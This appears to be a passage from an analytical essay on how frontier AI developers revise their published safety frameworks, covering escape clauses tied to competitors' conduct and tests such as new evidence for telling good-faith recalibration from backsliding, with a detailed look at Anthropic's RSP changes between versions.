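# Tests for Whether an AI Developer Has Revised Its Safety Commitments in Good Faith

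## What are AI developers' safety commitments, and why do revisions need testing?

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on how it will check its models for the ability to cause a catastrophe, and what it will do if it finds that ability. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI has the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework. These frameworks mostly cover biological and chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research or escape human control. Developers revise their frameworks and often loosen them. Outsiders then have to work out whether the developer has corrected a mistake or avoided a burden. Critics, developers and lawmakers have proposed several tests to tell which.

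### How an if-then commitment works

Most frameworks center on a conditional promise: if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer will have certain safeguards in place, and will delay the model if they are not ready. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, who had helped to develop the idea, works through an example about weapons. It begins with a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. A model crosses the threshold in this example if it could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. As a rough guide, Karnofsky suggests that the person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise, and that a substantial chance might be anything above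 10 percent.

Crossing the threshold triggers two safeguards. The developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice out of it. This is hard because users can "jailbreak" a model by finding patterns of dialogue that get round its training to refuse dangerous requests. The developer must also guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so well that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them, since anyone who holds the weights can undo the refusal training. Until the developer can do both, it should not deploy the model or even store it. Karnofsky adds that this probably means pausing further development once there are signs that the threshold is near. That pause accounts for most of the promise's burden on the developer and most of its effect.

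Someone also has to determine whether a model has crossed the threshold. The ideal experiment would give novices a basic laboratory and the model, ask them to make the weapon, and compare them with a control group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers use substitutes, most commonly sets of chemistry and biology questions that are easier than the real task. A model that does badly on these questions is unlikely to give good advice on making weapons, but doing well doesn't establish that a model can. Developers can leave a buffer by introducing the safeguards when tests suggest that the model is close to the threshold. A commitment of this kind can therefore take effect too early, if an easy test overstates the danger, or too late, if testers fail to draw out everything the model can do.

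The thresholds in real frameworks are usually vaguer than Karnofsky's. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the wording current in December 2025. Anthropic's threshold for weapons was the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain such weapons and use them. OpenAI's was "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats. The developer is the first to judge what counts as significant or meaningful.

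### Who writes the frameworks, and who can change them

The idea goes back to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, published in September 2023. METR, then called ARC Evals, is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic published the first such policy that same month, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. In May 2024, around the time of an international AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish their own frameworks. The Carnegie Endowment primer reprints the main terms. The companies promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, to explain how they chose them, and, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

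Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve developers that had published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. There were still twelve when Zhu collected the public versions for *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of how the frameworks change. The frameworks differ a good deal. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine and for halting development in eight. All twelve contained some provision for updating the policy.

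In each case the developer writes the framework and then applies it to its own models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve documents against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found that company executives usually made the final decisions. OpenAI's leadership, for example, was "responsible for all final decisions, including accepting residual risks."

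The developer also amends the document. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a forum post, quotes the 2024 version of Anthropic's policy, under which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board. That is more procedure than most of Anthropic's peers describe, but nobody outside Anthropic's own governance had to agree to the changes.

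Revisions to a framework matter more where the law holds the developer to it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes most risk management in the industry as voluntary, but adds that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into legal requirements. Stelling and colleagues note that one such law, California's SB-53, provides for fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although it is still unclear what would count as a violation. Under such a law, a developer that loosens its framework may also reduce its legal duty.

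METR recognized a version of this difficulty at the start. Its list of what a good policy needs included opportunities for third-party critique and some assurance that changes would not happen in a "rushed or opaque way".

### Why the text of a revision settles so little

Developers are sometimes right to loosen a safety commitment. The Carnegie Endowment primer describes work on if-then commitments as "experimenting and prototyping", and says that many of the tests and safeguards of 2024 could look ill-conceived after another year or two of learning. OpenAI labeled its first framework "Beta". METR worried in 2023 that the young science of evaluation might fail to produce tests that catch real warning signs without constantly raising false alarms. Developers who write rules for AI systems that do not yet exist will make some too lax and others too strict, and a developer that never relaxed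 a rule could not correct the ones that were too strict.

But a company that finds a promise burdensome can give the same explanation. Suppose a developer adopts Karnofsky's weapons commitment, with the line at a 10 percent chance of success, and later raises the line to 30 percent. It announces that it has learned from experience that the old figure was too cautious.

In one possible explanation for that announcement, the developer paid for a laboratory trial with a harmless stand-in for a pathogen and found that its question sets had badly overstated what novices could do with the model's help. Models that scored above the old threshold had given people little that a search engine could not. Because of that threshold, the company's security staff had to spend time on a danger that did not exist.

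Or the company had a new model ready to sell, the tests put it at 20 percent, the safeguards were six months late and a rival was about to launch. Somebody then noticed that the 10 percent figure had never had much of a basis. (It hadn't. Karnofsky gives it as an illustration.)

In a good-faith recalibration, a developer changes a safety commitment because it had set it badly. In backsliding, it loosens the commitment to avoid the burden of keeping it, whatever reason the company gives. The change in wording can be the same in both cases, and the announcement could be too, so comparing the old and new versions shows that the company now promises less, but not why.

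Real cases are likely to be less clear-cut than either story. A company examines a threshold most closely when it is about to cross it, so it would naturally discover that a commitment was wrong around the time the commitment starts to constrain it. The people involved may have both motives and may not know which one led them to make the change. A rough way to separate the two is to ask whether the company would have made the same change if keeping the old commitment had no downside for the company. Outsiders can seldom answer that question, so the tests serve as proxies for it.

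Stelling and colleagues encountered this problem when two companies, xAI and Google DeepMind, revised their frameworks during the study. In both cases, some commitments became weaker or less specific. The researchers do not accuse either company of bad faith. They acknowledge that the original commitments may have been poorly calibrated, and that a company might simplify its public document while its internal practice stays the same or even improves. But without a changelog and reasons for the changes, outsiders struggle to distinguish adaptation from weakening. The researchers add that this may matter most when a revision comes close to a high-stakes decision to release a model. Their observation rests on only two companies' revisions, but it would hold just as well for one because it concerns what a reader can infer from the old and new texts.

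The dispute over Anthropic's revision of February 2026 shows that giving reasons for a change does not settle the argument over it. Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, presented the change as "learning from design flaws and making improvements". In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one critic replied that people had expected the company to adjust its safeguards as it learned, but not to remove the if-then structure itself. The critic said that some people had made career decisions in reliance on that structure. Karnofsky answered that people should expect a completely new kind of risk management to change dramatically. Both sides appealed to learning, but they disagreed about how much of a commitment it can justify changing.

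Another critic in the same discussion went further and argued that a company has committed itself to nothing if it can change the commitment at any time. There would then be little point in testing revisions, since there was never a promise to break. This seems too strong, because people and institutions often bind themselves to rules they have the power to change, and such rules constrain them to the extent that changing them is slow, visible and awkward to justify. Every framework that METR examined had a provision for updates, so readers had fair warning that the terms could change, but not of which reasons for changing them would be acceptable. The tests are attempts to specify those reasons.

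### What a test can look for

Good faith is a state of mind, which documents don't reveal. In a company, it is also unclear whose state of mind matters. The engineer who wrote a new safety threshold may have believed the company's explanation for it, while the executive who approved it was thinking about the launch date.

What an outsider can look for are marks that an honest revision should usually bear. The reasoning is the kind that an auditor uses on a set of accounts. Some things come easily to a company that really has found a mistake and are awkward for a company that is making excuses. In the weapons example, the developer with the laboratory trial already has results that it can show to someone. The developer with the late safeguards would have to go and find some. If the marks are there, that is evidence of good faith, and if they are missing, that is evidence against it; neither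 is proof. Five tests of this sort recur in the debate:

- New evidence: the developer can point to something it has learned since it made the commitment, and what it learned bears on the part that it changed.
- Published reasons: the developer states what it changed and why, in enough detail for a reader to find each change and dispute it.
- Outside review: people whom the developer does not control have examined the revision and can make their view known.
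- Equal readiness to tighten: the developer also strengthens its commitments when the evidence points that way.
- A heavier burden of proof for loosening: the developer demands stronger grounds for lowering a safeguard than for raising one.

Each of these can wrongly pass a retreat or fail an honest correction. The developer with the late safeguards could order a study after making its decision, pick out the convenient results and write them up at length, and it would then have both evidence and reasons to show. The developer with the honest trial might be unable to publish the most persuasive part of its case, because a detailed account of where novices go wrong in making a pathogen would help others make one. An observer who insisted on full publication would mistake that honest correction for a retreat.

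If a retreat passes the test, the public loses a safeguard and the company is wrongly judged to be honest. If an honest correction fails, the company either keeps a rule it knows is bad or harms its reputation by fixing it, and other companies will notice. Making a test stricter generally makes the first error less likely and the second more likely.

The right balance depends partly on what one thinks frameworks are for. Stelling and colleagues say that a framework can help a developer learn to manage risks that nobody yet understands well, and can also serve as a standard to which outsiders hold the developer. People who care mainly about learning will want ample room for revision and will worry about punishing honest corrections. Regulators and others who rely on the published text have more to fear from a test that lets a retreat pass. Stelling and colleagues judged that the frameworks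 at the time were better suited to learning than to accountability.

Strict tests may also discourage companies from making specific promises. A developer that expects trouble whenever it loosens a number has a reason not to publish numbers. Most of the frameworks in the study already hedged their commitments to pause with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". A company that wrote its policy that way from the start has little left to loosen, so it could pass every test of its revisions despite having promised less than a company that fails them.

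## On what terms have developers reserved the right to loosen their commitments?

Several developers have written escape clauses into their frameworks, stating when they may lower their own safeguards. These clauses usually allow a developer to relax its safeguards if a competitor builds an equally dangerous model and guards it poorly. The companies have in effect proposed their own tests for when they may promise less.

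The clauses differ in what triggers them, what proof the developer must have, what it must publish, and what minimum safeguards it must still keep.

### Anthropic's emergency clause and the footnote that replaced it

Version 1.0 of the RSP, which Anthropic (2023) put into effect that September, had an ordinary procedure for correcting a rule that proved too strict. If a model in training set off a warning test and the next level of safeguards wasn't ready, Anthropic would pause training and analyze the risk. If it then found that the test had been overly conservative and that the model was nowhere near dangerous, it would design new tests, update the public policy with the board's approval, and only then resume training. The order matters because training would stay paused under the old rule while the company gathered evidence against it.

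A separate provision covered an "extreme emergency". Anthropic's example was a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was likely and imminent unless it was stopped, when AI itself would help with the defense. Anthropic could then "envisage a substantial loosening of these restrictions". It would act only in consultation with governmental authorities and would present the "compelling case" for doing so publicly "to the extent possible".

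Both duties are softer than they first look. The duty to consult a government doesn't require its consent, and Anthropic didn't specify which governments it had in mind. A company could also withhold its case on grounds of secrecy, which would be easy to claim in a crisis involving a rogue state. The trigger was very narrow, though, and an ordinary commercial rival would not have met it. A footnote elsewhere in the policy ruled out another way of using rivals as a reason to loosen safeguards. Anthropic could move a model to a lower safety level if society's defenses improved or if dangerous information became easier to find, but it would not count information that had become available through other companies' language models. The stated purpose was to avoid a "race to the bottom".

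In October 2024, version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced the emergency clause with a broader footnote. It said the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed "a serious risk for the world". Anthropic had justified the 2023 clause on the grounds that it might need AI to fend off a catastrophe, but it justified the footnote by reasoning that its own contribution to the danger would be small once another developer had created most of it.

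Under the footnote, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and "invest significantly" in persuading the US government to regulate that risk down to an acceptable level. Anthropic no longer had to consult a government beforehand, and the footnote set no standard of proof and no floor. Some publicity would probably have followed anyway, because the footnote belongs to the passage on policy changes, under which Anthropic updates the public text before any change takes effect and records the differences in a changelog.

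That changelog covers the changes Anthropic considered most notable in October 2024 and does not mention the footnote. Readers had to find it by comparing the two versions, as *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* did. The footnote was still in force after the May 2025 revision, and version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has a whole appendix of "Commitments Related to Competitors".

### Section 4.3 of OpenAI's framework

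OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, as section 4.3 of version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The clause covers cases where another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability but without comparable safeguards. High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, while Critical capability creates an unprecedented route to such harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

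If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards that it requires in the same area of capability, such as cybersecurity. It may do so only on these conditions:

- It assesses that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's, and shares information to validate that claim.

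This clause is the most demanding of them, but it has several gaps. OpenAI must share evidence that its safeguards are still stronger than the other developer's, but the clause does not explicitly require it to publish evidence that the trigger occurred. If the careless developer has almost no safeguards, OpenAI needs very little to be "more protective." The main constraint is then the condition on overall risk, which OpenAI assesses itself. It is also unclear whether the clause would let OpenAI "adjust" its commitment at the Critical level, where it had promised to halt development until it specified what safeguards would suffice, and had not yet done so.

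OpenAI's public announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, describes a slightly narrower trigger, in which a rival "releases" a high-risk system. Under section 4.3 itself, developing one could be enough. Outsiders can try out a released model, but they would have to take OpenAI's word about one that a competitor kept in its own data center.

A rival's conduct can also affect OpenAI's decisions even if OpenAI does not invoke section 4.3. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, judges whether the safeguards for a planned release are sufficient. Under section 4.2, the group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including public evidence of how other companies guard their models. It could therefore judge modest safeguards sufficient because a competitor's models are badly guarded, and OpenAI would have no adjustment to its requirements to acknowledge. OpenAI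 does commit to publishing its reasoning for major releases, with redactions, so a careful reader might still find the comparison there.

### Google DeepMind's running comparison

Google DeepMind has made the comparison with other developers' models a routine part of its release process. Version 3.0, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), applied from September 2025 until version 3.1, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), replaced it in April 2026. Before Google releases a model that has crossed a threshold for misuse, its staff prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk enough. They may consider what other publicly available models can do and how well their developers guard them. Google says that if similar models have few safeguards, the risk added by its own release "is likely low".

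Google has a comparable rule for protecting model weights. It recommends a security level for each threshold but may accept a lower one if its security matches or exceeds what others apply to similar models. OpenAI, by contrast, would have to do better than its rival. For models that could speed up AI research, Google's list of release factors omits competitors' safeguards, but the security comparison still applies.

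Version 3.0 does not require Google to announce that a competitor's weak safeguards tipped a decision. There may be nothing distinct to announce, since Google weighs the comparison as one factor in its judgment and never invokes a clause. The minimum standard is an "acceptable level" of risk, and an internal governance body decides whether the model meets it.

| Provision | Trigger | Proof required | Publication duty | Remaining floor |
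|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, RSP 1.0 | "Extreme emergency", such as a rogue state about to cause global catastrophe | A "compelling case", after consulting governments | Present the case publicly "to the extent possible" | None stated |
| Anthropic, RSP 2.0 | Another developer passes or nears a threshold without equivalent safeguards, posing a serious risk to the world | None stated | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate | None stated |
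| OpenAI, section 4.3 | Another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | "Rigorously confirm" the event; assess that overall risk does not meaningfully rise | Acknowledge the adjustment; share information on the strength of its safeguards | More protective than the other developer |
| Google, version 3.0 | Similar public models have weaker safeguards or security | Internal safety case or assessment | None specific to the comparison | "Acceptable level" of risk, as judged internally |

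*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined thirteen frameworks, those of METR's twelve developers and one from Shanghai AI Lab, and found that at least six also compare the developer with its rivals, explicitly or implicitly: Anthropic's, OpenAI's, Google DeepMind's, Meta's, Microsoft's and Amazon's. Meta builds the comparison into its threshold, since a model counts as critical only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". Once a competitor has released an equally capable model, Meta's might never cross the threshold, so Meta would have no safeguard to loosen and there would be no revision to test. OpenAI and Anthropic measured their thresholds for biological weapons against the tools available in 2021 and 2023 respectively. A competitor's release can't move those thresholds, but it can change what the developer does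 after crossing them.

### Which conditions an outsider could check

The conditions that require public disclosure are the easiest to check. If OpenAI invoked section 4.3, anyone could look for its acknowledgment and see whether it had shared information about its safeguards. Under version 1.0, anyone could have looked for Anthropic's public case, and the governments concerned could have confirmed that Anthropic had consulted them. Under version 2.0, Anthropic's submissions to lawmakers would show some of its effort to win regulation, but people could still disagree about whether it had invested "significantly".

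Outsiders can't easily notice when a required announcement is missing, though they can confirm one that was made. If a company quietly relaxed its internal monitoring because a rival had none, the public wouldn't see the change and would have no reason to ask for the announcement that should have accompanied it.

Triggers are harder to apply. Williams and colleagues break the developer's task into steps, each difficult even for a company with plenty of staff and money. The developer has to establish that a competitor's model has crossed a threshold, and companies struggle to establish this about their own models. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards while it was still working out whether the model needed them. For a competitor's model, the developer may have only the competitor's publications, whose claims about the model can be incomplete or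 exaggerated.

The developer also has to show that the competitor's safeguards are weaker. Companies keep some safeguards confidential, and testing a model from outside doesn't reveal all of them. Two companies may also get equivalent protection from different techniques. A developer that overrates a rival's model or underrates its safeguards will wrongly conclude that it may loosen its own commitments. Joint testing could help, and Williams and colleagues point out that some companies have already collaborated on evaluations, but none of the frameworks they studied describes how to make the comparison.

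The next judgment is whether a second poorly guarded model would add to total risk. A single determined terrorist who can already get help from a careless company's model may gain almost nothing from another, but Williams and colleagues give reasons why the risk generally does increase. Accidents, such as harmful medical advice, probably increase with the number of people who use poorly guarded models. Two models with slightly different strengths can also be more dangerous together than either is alone.

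Small increases can add up too. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careless company's model creates ten chances in 10,000 of a catastrophe each year, and that another developer would add one more by relaxing its safeguards. That developer might reasonably say that a 10% increase is not meaningful. If five developers do this in turn, the total rises from ten to fifteen, but the fifth developer's addition looks smaller than the first's because it is compared with a total of fourteen. Each developer could pass its own test honestly, and an outsider who checked them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

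### The case for having a clause

The argument for escape clauses starts from the fact that some safeguards do little good unless everybody adopts them, as Google notes in the overview of its framework. If a company holds back a model for six months while a careless rival sells a similar one, it loses six months of business and the public may be hardly any safer. If the cautious company falls behind for good, the most advanced models will belong to people who care less about safety. Williams and colleagues accept that scaling back in such a case seems reasonable at first sight, and add that the worry about falling behind is especially strong in a "high-stakes, global technology race", a phrase from Karnofsky's 2024 article on if-then commitments.

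Such a clause may also make the rest of the framework more believable. Few people would expect a company to keep an unconditional promise to stop if stopping would ruin it and achieve nothing, so the promise would give little reassurance. A company that states its exceptions can more credibly promise to follow the rule in every other case.

Williams and colleagues find this kind of reasoning odd by the standards of other industries. It is hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to let it cut back on safety because a competitor had killed more passengers. The closest parallel they offer is biological research, where one more laboratory working on a virus may add little risk if several already handle it. But those laboratories work under strict government oversight, and a regulator can reject the argument.

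The clause can also weaken the pressure the commitment was meant to create. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky recalls that one of his original goals for these policies was a "forcing function", meaning that a company that can't train its next model until certain protections exist has a strong reason to build them quickly. Managers have less reason to hurry if they expect a competitor to trigger the escape clause before those protections are ready. With many developers in the market, at least one will usually have worse safeguards, so the conditions for a trigger as broad as the one in version 2.0 of the RSP could be met fairly often.

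Rules that applied to every developer would remove much of the problem. In 2023, METR described voluntary policies as a testbed for such regulation, which would restrict dangerous models regardless of who built them. Anthropic's promise to press for regulation mattered because, if the effort succeeded, the competitor would have to adopt safeguards and Anthropic would lose its reason for going without them.

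### Whether the conditions bind

Some object that a promise doesn't bind a company that can rewrite it, and the same objection applies to escape clauses. The company could already loosen its commitments by amending its framework. An escape clause only adds conditions, which the company can avoid by amending the framework instead. If the commitments are vague, it doesn't even need to amend them. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI's framework "isn't much of a commitment", referring to the level of assurance OpenAI has to reach.

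Even so, invoking a clause differs from rewriting the policy. The company wrote the conditions before it knew which model they would apply to, so it had less chance to fit them to a particular launch. Employees and customers could read the exception in advance and decide how far to rely on the rule. An exception for one area of capability also leaves the rest of the framework in place, whereas a rewrite can change everything at once. The distinction may also matter legally. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that these frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A developer still follows its published framework when it lowers a safeguard under an existing clause, but not when it does so without a clause or an amendment.

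When a company rewrites a threshold, it usually argues that the old one was badly set. If it invokes a competitor clause instead, it can concede that its old safeguard was right but argue that another developer's actions have made the safeguard no longer worthwhile. Outsiders can then investigate whether the other developer's model and safeguards are as the company describes them, which is a more definite question than what the company's motives are.

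These conditions constrain a company only if it leaves them in place until it wants to loosen its commitments. Anthropic's policy required it to consult governments before an emergency loosening, but the company removed that requirement after thirteen months in an ordinary revision.

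## Does the revision rest on new evidence?

When a developer loosens a commitment, it usually explains that it has learned something since making it. Anthropic, for example, presented version 2.0 of its RSP in October 2024 as an update "to account for the lessons we've learned over the last year". To apply the evidence test, an outsider finds out what the lesson was and makes four checks:

1. The developer has published the evidence, in enough detail for others to assess it.
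2. The evidence was not available when the developer made the commitment.
3. The evidence bears on the clause that changed.
4. The evidence would have justified the looser clause at the start, if the developer had had it then.

In the earlier example, a developer raises its weapons threshold from a 10 percent chance of success to 30 percent after a laboratory trial. The trial passes the second check if it took place after the company set the original threshold. It passes the third because it measured what novices could do with the model's help. It would not justify a looser cybersecurity threshold in the same revision, although a reader could miss this if the company announced both changes together and attributed them to experience.

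For the fourth check, the outsider compares the size of the finding with the size of the change. If novices with the model did no better than novices with a search engine, the company never had a good reason to set the line at 10 percent. If novices with the model did only slightly worse than the testers had expected, the trial might justify raising the line to 12 percent but not to 30.

### A model in water pollution law

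The second and fourth checks closely resemble a rule in the US Clean Water Act. Under the Act, factories and sewage plants need permits that limit the pollutants they discharge. Section 402(o), which Congress added in 1987, generally bars regulators from weakening those limits when they renew or change a permit. Lawyers call this an anti-backsliding rule, though it applies whatever the motive for the change.

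One exception covers new information. A regulator may weaken a limit if it has information that was not available when it issued the permit and that would have justified a weaker limit at that time. These conditions prevent a discharger from rearguing facts that the regulator had already weighed, or from getting a weaker limit by citing a new fact too slight to have justified one. Revised regulations, guidance and test methods do not count as new information.

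The Act has a separate exception for a discharger that installed the required equipment, ran it properly and still could not meet the limit. Congress therefore treated difficulty in complying separately from new information.

Nobody appears to have proposed the new-information exception for AI safety frameworks. California's SB-53, as Zhu describes it, requires a large developer to publish a justification within thirty days of materially modifying its framework, but the justification need not rest on new evidence. The analogy is also imperfect because a regulator decides whether a discharger qualifies for the exception, whereas an AI developer would usually decide for itself whether it qualifies.

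### What the evidence has to show

The fourth check depends on what counts as justifying a clause. A company might truthfully say that it would never have made a promise if it had known how burdensome it would be to keep. If that burden counted as justification, almost any retreat would pass the check. The check is useful only if the evidence has to justify the looser clause in terms of the commitment's purpose of keeping the risk of catastrophe acceptably low.

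New evidence that a danger is smaller than the developer thought can justify relaxing a safeguard, because the developer can still give the public the level of safety it promised.

Evidence that a safety commitment is expensive doesn't show that the danger is smaller. If a security standard turns out to cost three times its budget, the model is still as dangerous as before and as attractive to thieves. Cost can be a good reason to change a rule, for instance when an expensive safeguard of little value takes money from a better one. But the developer is then making a claim about how much risk is worth accepting, and people who would bear that risk may disagree. It shouldn't present the change as a response to new evidence about the danger.

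Evidence that competitors have not followed is often easy to confirm and may well be new. It affects how much good the safeguard does, but it doesn't make the model any safer. A developer making a unilateral promise also knows at the time that others may not follow. Karnofsky points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's policy had always flagged this possibility. A developer that foresaw the problem and wrote an exception for it can invoke the exception, but can hardly call the problem new information.

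Evidence that a rule has created bad incentives is harder to classify. It concerns safety, since it suggests that the rule protects people less well than its drafters intended, but it supports a better rule, which need not be looser. One of Anthropic's later arguments for version 3.0, as GovAI reports it, was that thresholds with burdensome consequences gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed them. Having an outside body make the declaration would address that problem without loosening the rule.

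### What Anthropic said its first year had taught it

Anthropic's revision from version 1.0 to version 2.0 gives the test a real case. Zhu found that 57 existing commitments changed in substance. Of these, 47 became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document or a non-binding section, and 10 became stronger. Anthropic also added 22. Its changelog gives reasons for the main changes, including these:

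| Commitment | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full round of tests | After each fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | After a fourfold rise, or six months of improvements made after initial training | A three-month cycle favored frequent tests over thorough ones |
| Autonomy threshold | Triggers stronger safeguards | A "checkpoint" that triggers more assessment and preparation | Abilities at the original level would not require those safeguards |
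| Safety buffer | Sixfold | Informal forecasts of how far a model may improve | The science is too immature to fix a precise buffer |
| Choice of tests | Specified in advance | A reasoned case that the model is far enough from the threshold | Fixed tests may miss new risks or be too cautious |
| Baseline security | Covers "distillation" attacks | No longer covers them | Models at this level are not yet dangerous enough |

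Effective compute is a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. In a distillation attack, someone trains a new model on the outputs of another.

The change to the testing interval comes closest to passing. Anthropic could only have learned how a three-month cycle affected its staff by working under one, and that experience is directly relevant to the clause. Version 2.0 also requires more work in each full assessment, since staff must map how someone could misuse a model, test versions without safety training and forecast further improvement. But the published evidence is a single sentence in the changelog, with no account of which work the teams had neglected or why six months was better than four.

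The new interval can also run past six months, because Anthropic promised to check "routinely" whether a full assessment was due but did not define the word. In the discussion under *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the post's author gave the example of a check at five and a half months, when no assessment is due yet, followed by another at seven and a half, which would put the full assessment well past six months. The author thought a six-month interval was fine for the time being, but less comfortable once models came closer to being dangerous.

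The autonomy threshold is a weaker case. Version 1.0 required stronger safeguards for a model that succeeded at more than half of a class of tasks. These were tasks that take an expert two to eight hours and could be precursors to a model copying itself and surviving without human help. Anthropic explained in 2024 that this had been "an attempt to establish some threshold" while it developed a better sense of the threats, and that it now believed that level of capability was too low to require the safeguards. That may be right, but the changelog gives no evidence for it. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic says that commissioned research, expert discussions and forecasters, among other sources, informed its overall choice of capabilities. It doesn't say which of them were relevant to this threshold, so the change fails the first check and an outsider can't carry out the other three.

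The case for dropping the sixfold buffer fails for a different reason. The buffer was a margin between the models Anthropic tested and the danger threshold. Because it was larger than the fourfold rise that triggered a new round of tests, a model that had just passed should still have been below the threshold at the next round. Anthropic gave up the sixfold figure because nobody could confidently say what the right one was. But that uncertainty could justify a tenfold buffer as easily as none. It was also not new, since METR had warned in 2023 that the science of evaluation was young.

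Anthropic's new threshold for AI research shows how a developer could make later revisions easier to judge. A model crosses it if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or if it speeds up AI progress so much that two years' worth happens in one. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had been growing about 35-fold a year by multiplying the growth from computing power (4.2), better algorithms (2.8) and improvements made after initial training (3). Fitting two years of that growth into one would mean a rise of about 1,225-fold, which Anthropic rounded to a thousandfold.

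Anthropic cited published research for the first two factors and called the third an "informal estimate". If later research lowered the third factor from 3 to 2, the same calculation would give a threshold of about 550-fold. Readers could see which number had changed and whether the new threshold followed from it. They couldn't check a change to the old autonomy threshold this way, because Anthropic published no derivation of it.

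### SaferAI's criticism

SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses developers' risk management, considered version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy a step backwards. It argued that the policy had become weaker and vaguer because Anthropic had replaced precisely defined thresholds and safeguards with general descriptions.

A commenter on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* went through the claim item by item and partly agreed. The commenter thought the threshold for AI research was much higher than the old autonomy threshold and the standard for releasing dangerous models was somewhat weaker, but the weapons threshold and the security standard had not clearly weakened. The commenter also thought the new policy was vaguer overall, though the old one had been less precise than SaferAI suggested. Another commenter thought the new security standard was in some ways more specific, because it listed the kinds of attacker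 Anthropic had to keep out, while the old one referred to "non-state actors".

The vagueness matters because the evidence test can only be applied to definite commitments. A commenter on another forum post, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, complained that "practically nothing is predefined" in version 2.0, including the tests and the responses to them. If a framework says only that a model must be "sufficiently far" from a threshold, its developer can change what it treats as sufficient without revising the text. Outsiders would not know that there was a change to justify, and no later finding could show that the clause was wrong.

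Anthropic says it dropped fixed tests because its most accurate tests changed so often that asking the board to approve each one in advance was impractical. That supports letting staff choose better tests, but it doesn't show that the company needed freedom to decide after testing what result would be good enough.

### Did the pause commitment survive?

Version 1.0 committed Anthropic to pause training or delay releases whenever its ability to build more powerful models outstripped its ability to follow the safety procedures those models required. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement Anthropic prepared for the British government, called this "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. People disagree about when Anthropic loosened the commitment.

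Zhu classifies the commitment as silently weakened in version 2.0, meaning that Anthropic's published account of the revision does not identify the change. The term implies nothing about motive. GovAI treats the commitment as continuing through versions 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 until version 3.0 dropped it, though GovAI mentions in a footnote a debate over how strong the commitment ever was.

The text of version 2.0 explains most of the disagreement. If a model needs the stricter ASL-3 safeguards and Anthropic can't implement them immediately, it promises to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer may approve simpler temporary measures that give the same assurance. If those measures are inadequate, Anthropic will withdraw the model or, if the problem is security, delete its weights. In the same list, Anthropic also promises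 to pause training any model that is at least as capable as one that already requires ASL-3 security, until that security is in place and Anthropic has established that it is sufficient. Version 2.2 still had this provision.

So "weakened" seems to be the right word for the 2024 change, and "removed" would be wrong. The 2023 promise was general, while the 2024 pause covers a particular situation, and training may resume before the safeguards for releasing the model are ready. Zhu's entry makes the change look starker than the full text does, because it quotes the passage on interim measures but omits the training pause that follows. But Zhu also records the end of that pause in version 3.0 as a second weakening, this one announced. On that account, Anthropic narrowed the commitment in 2024 and gave it up in 2026, which fits GovAI's date for the final step.

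On either reading, Anthropic offered no evidence for the narrower version. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic described itself as "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The obvious way to support the change was to show that temporary measures could protect a model as well as the full standard. In the policy, Anthropic says only that, with such measures available, stronger restrictions "should rarely be necessary".

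### Flaws that people find through use

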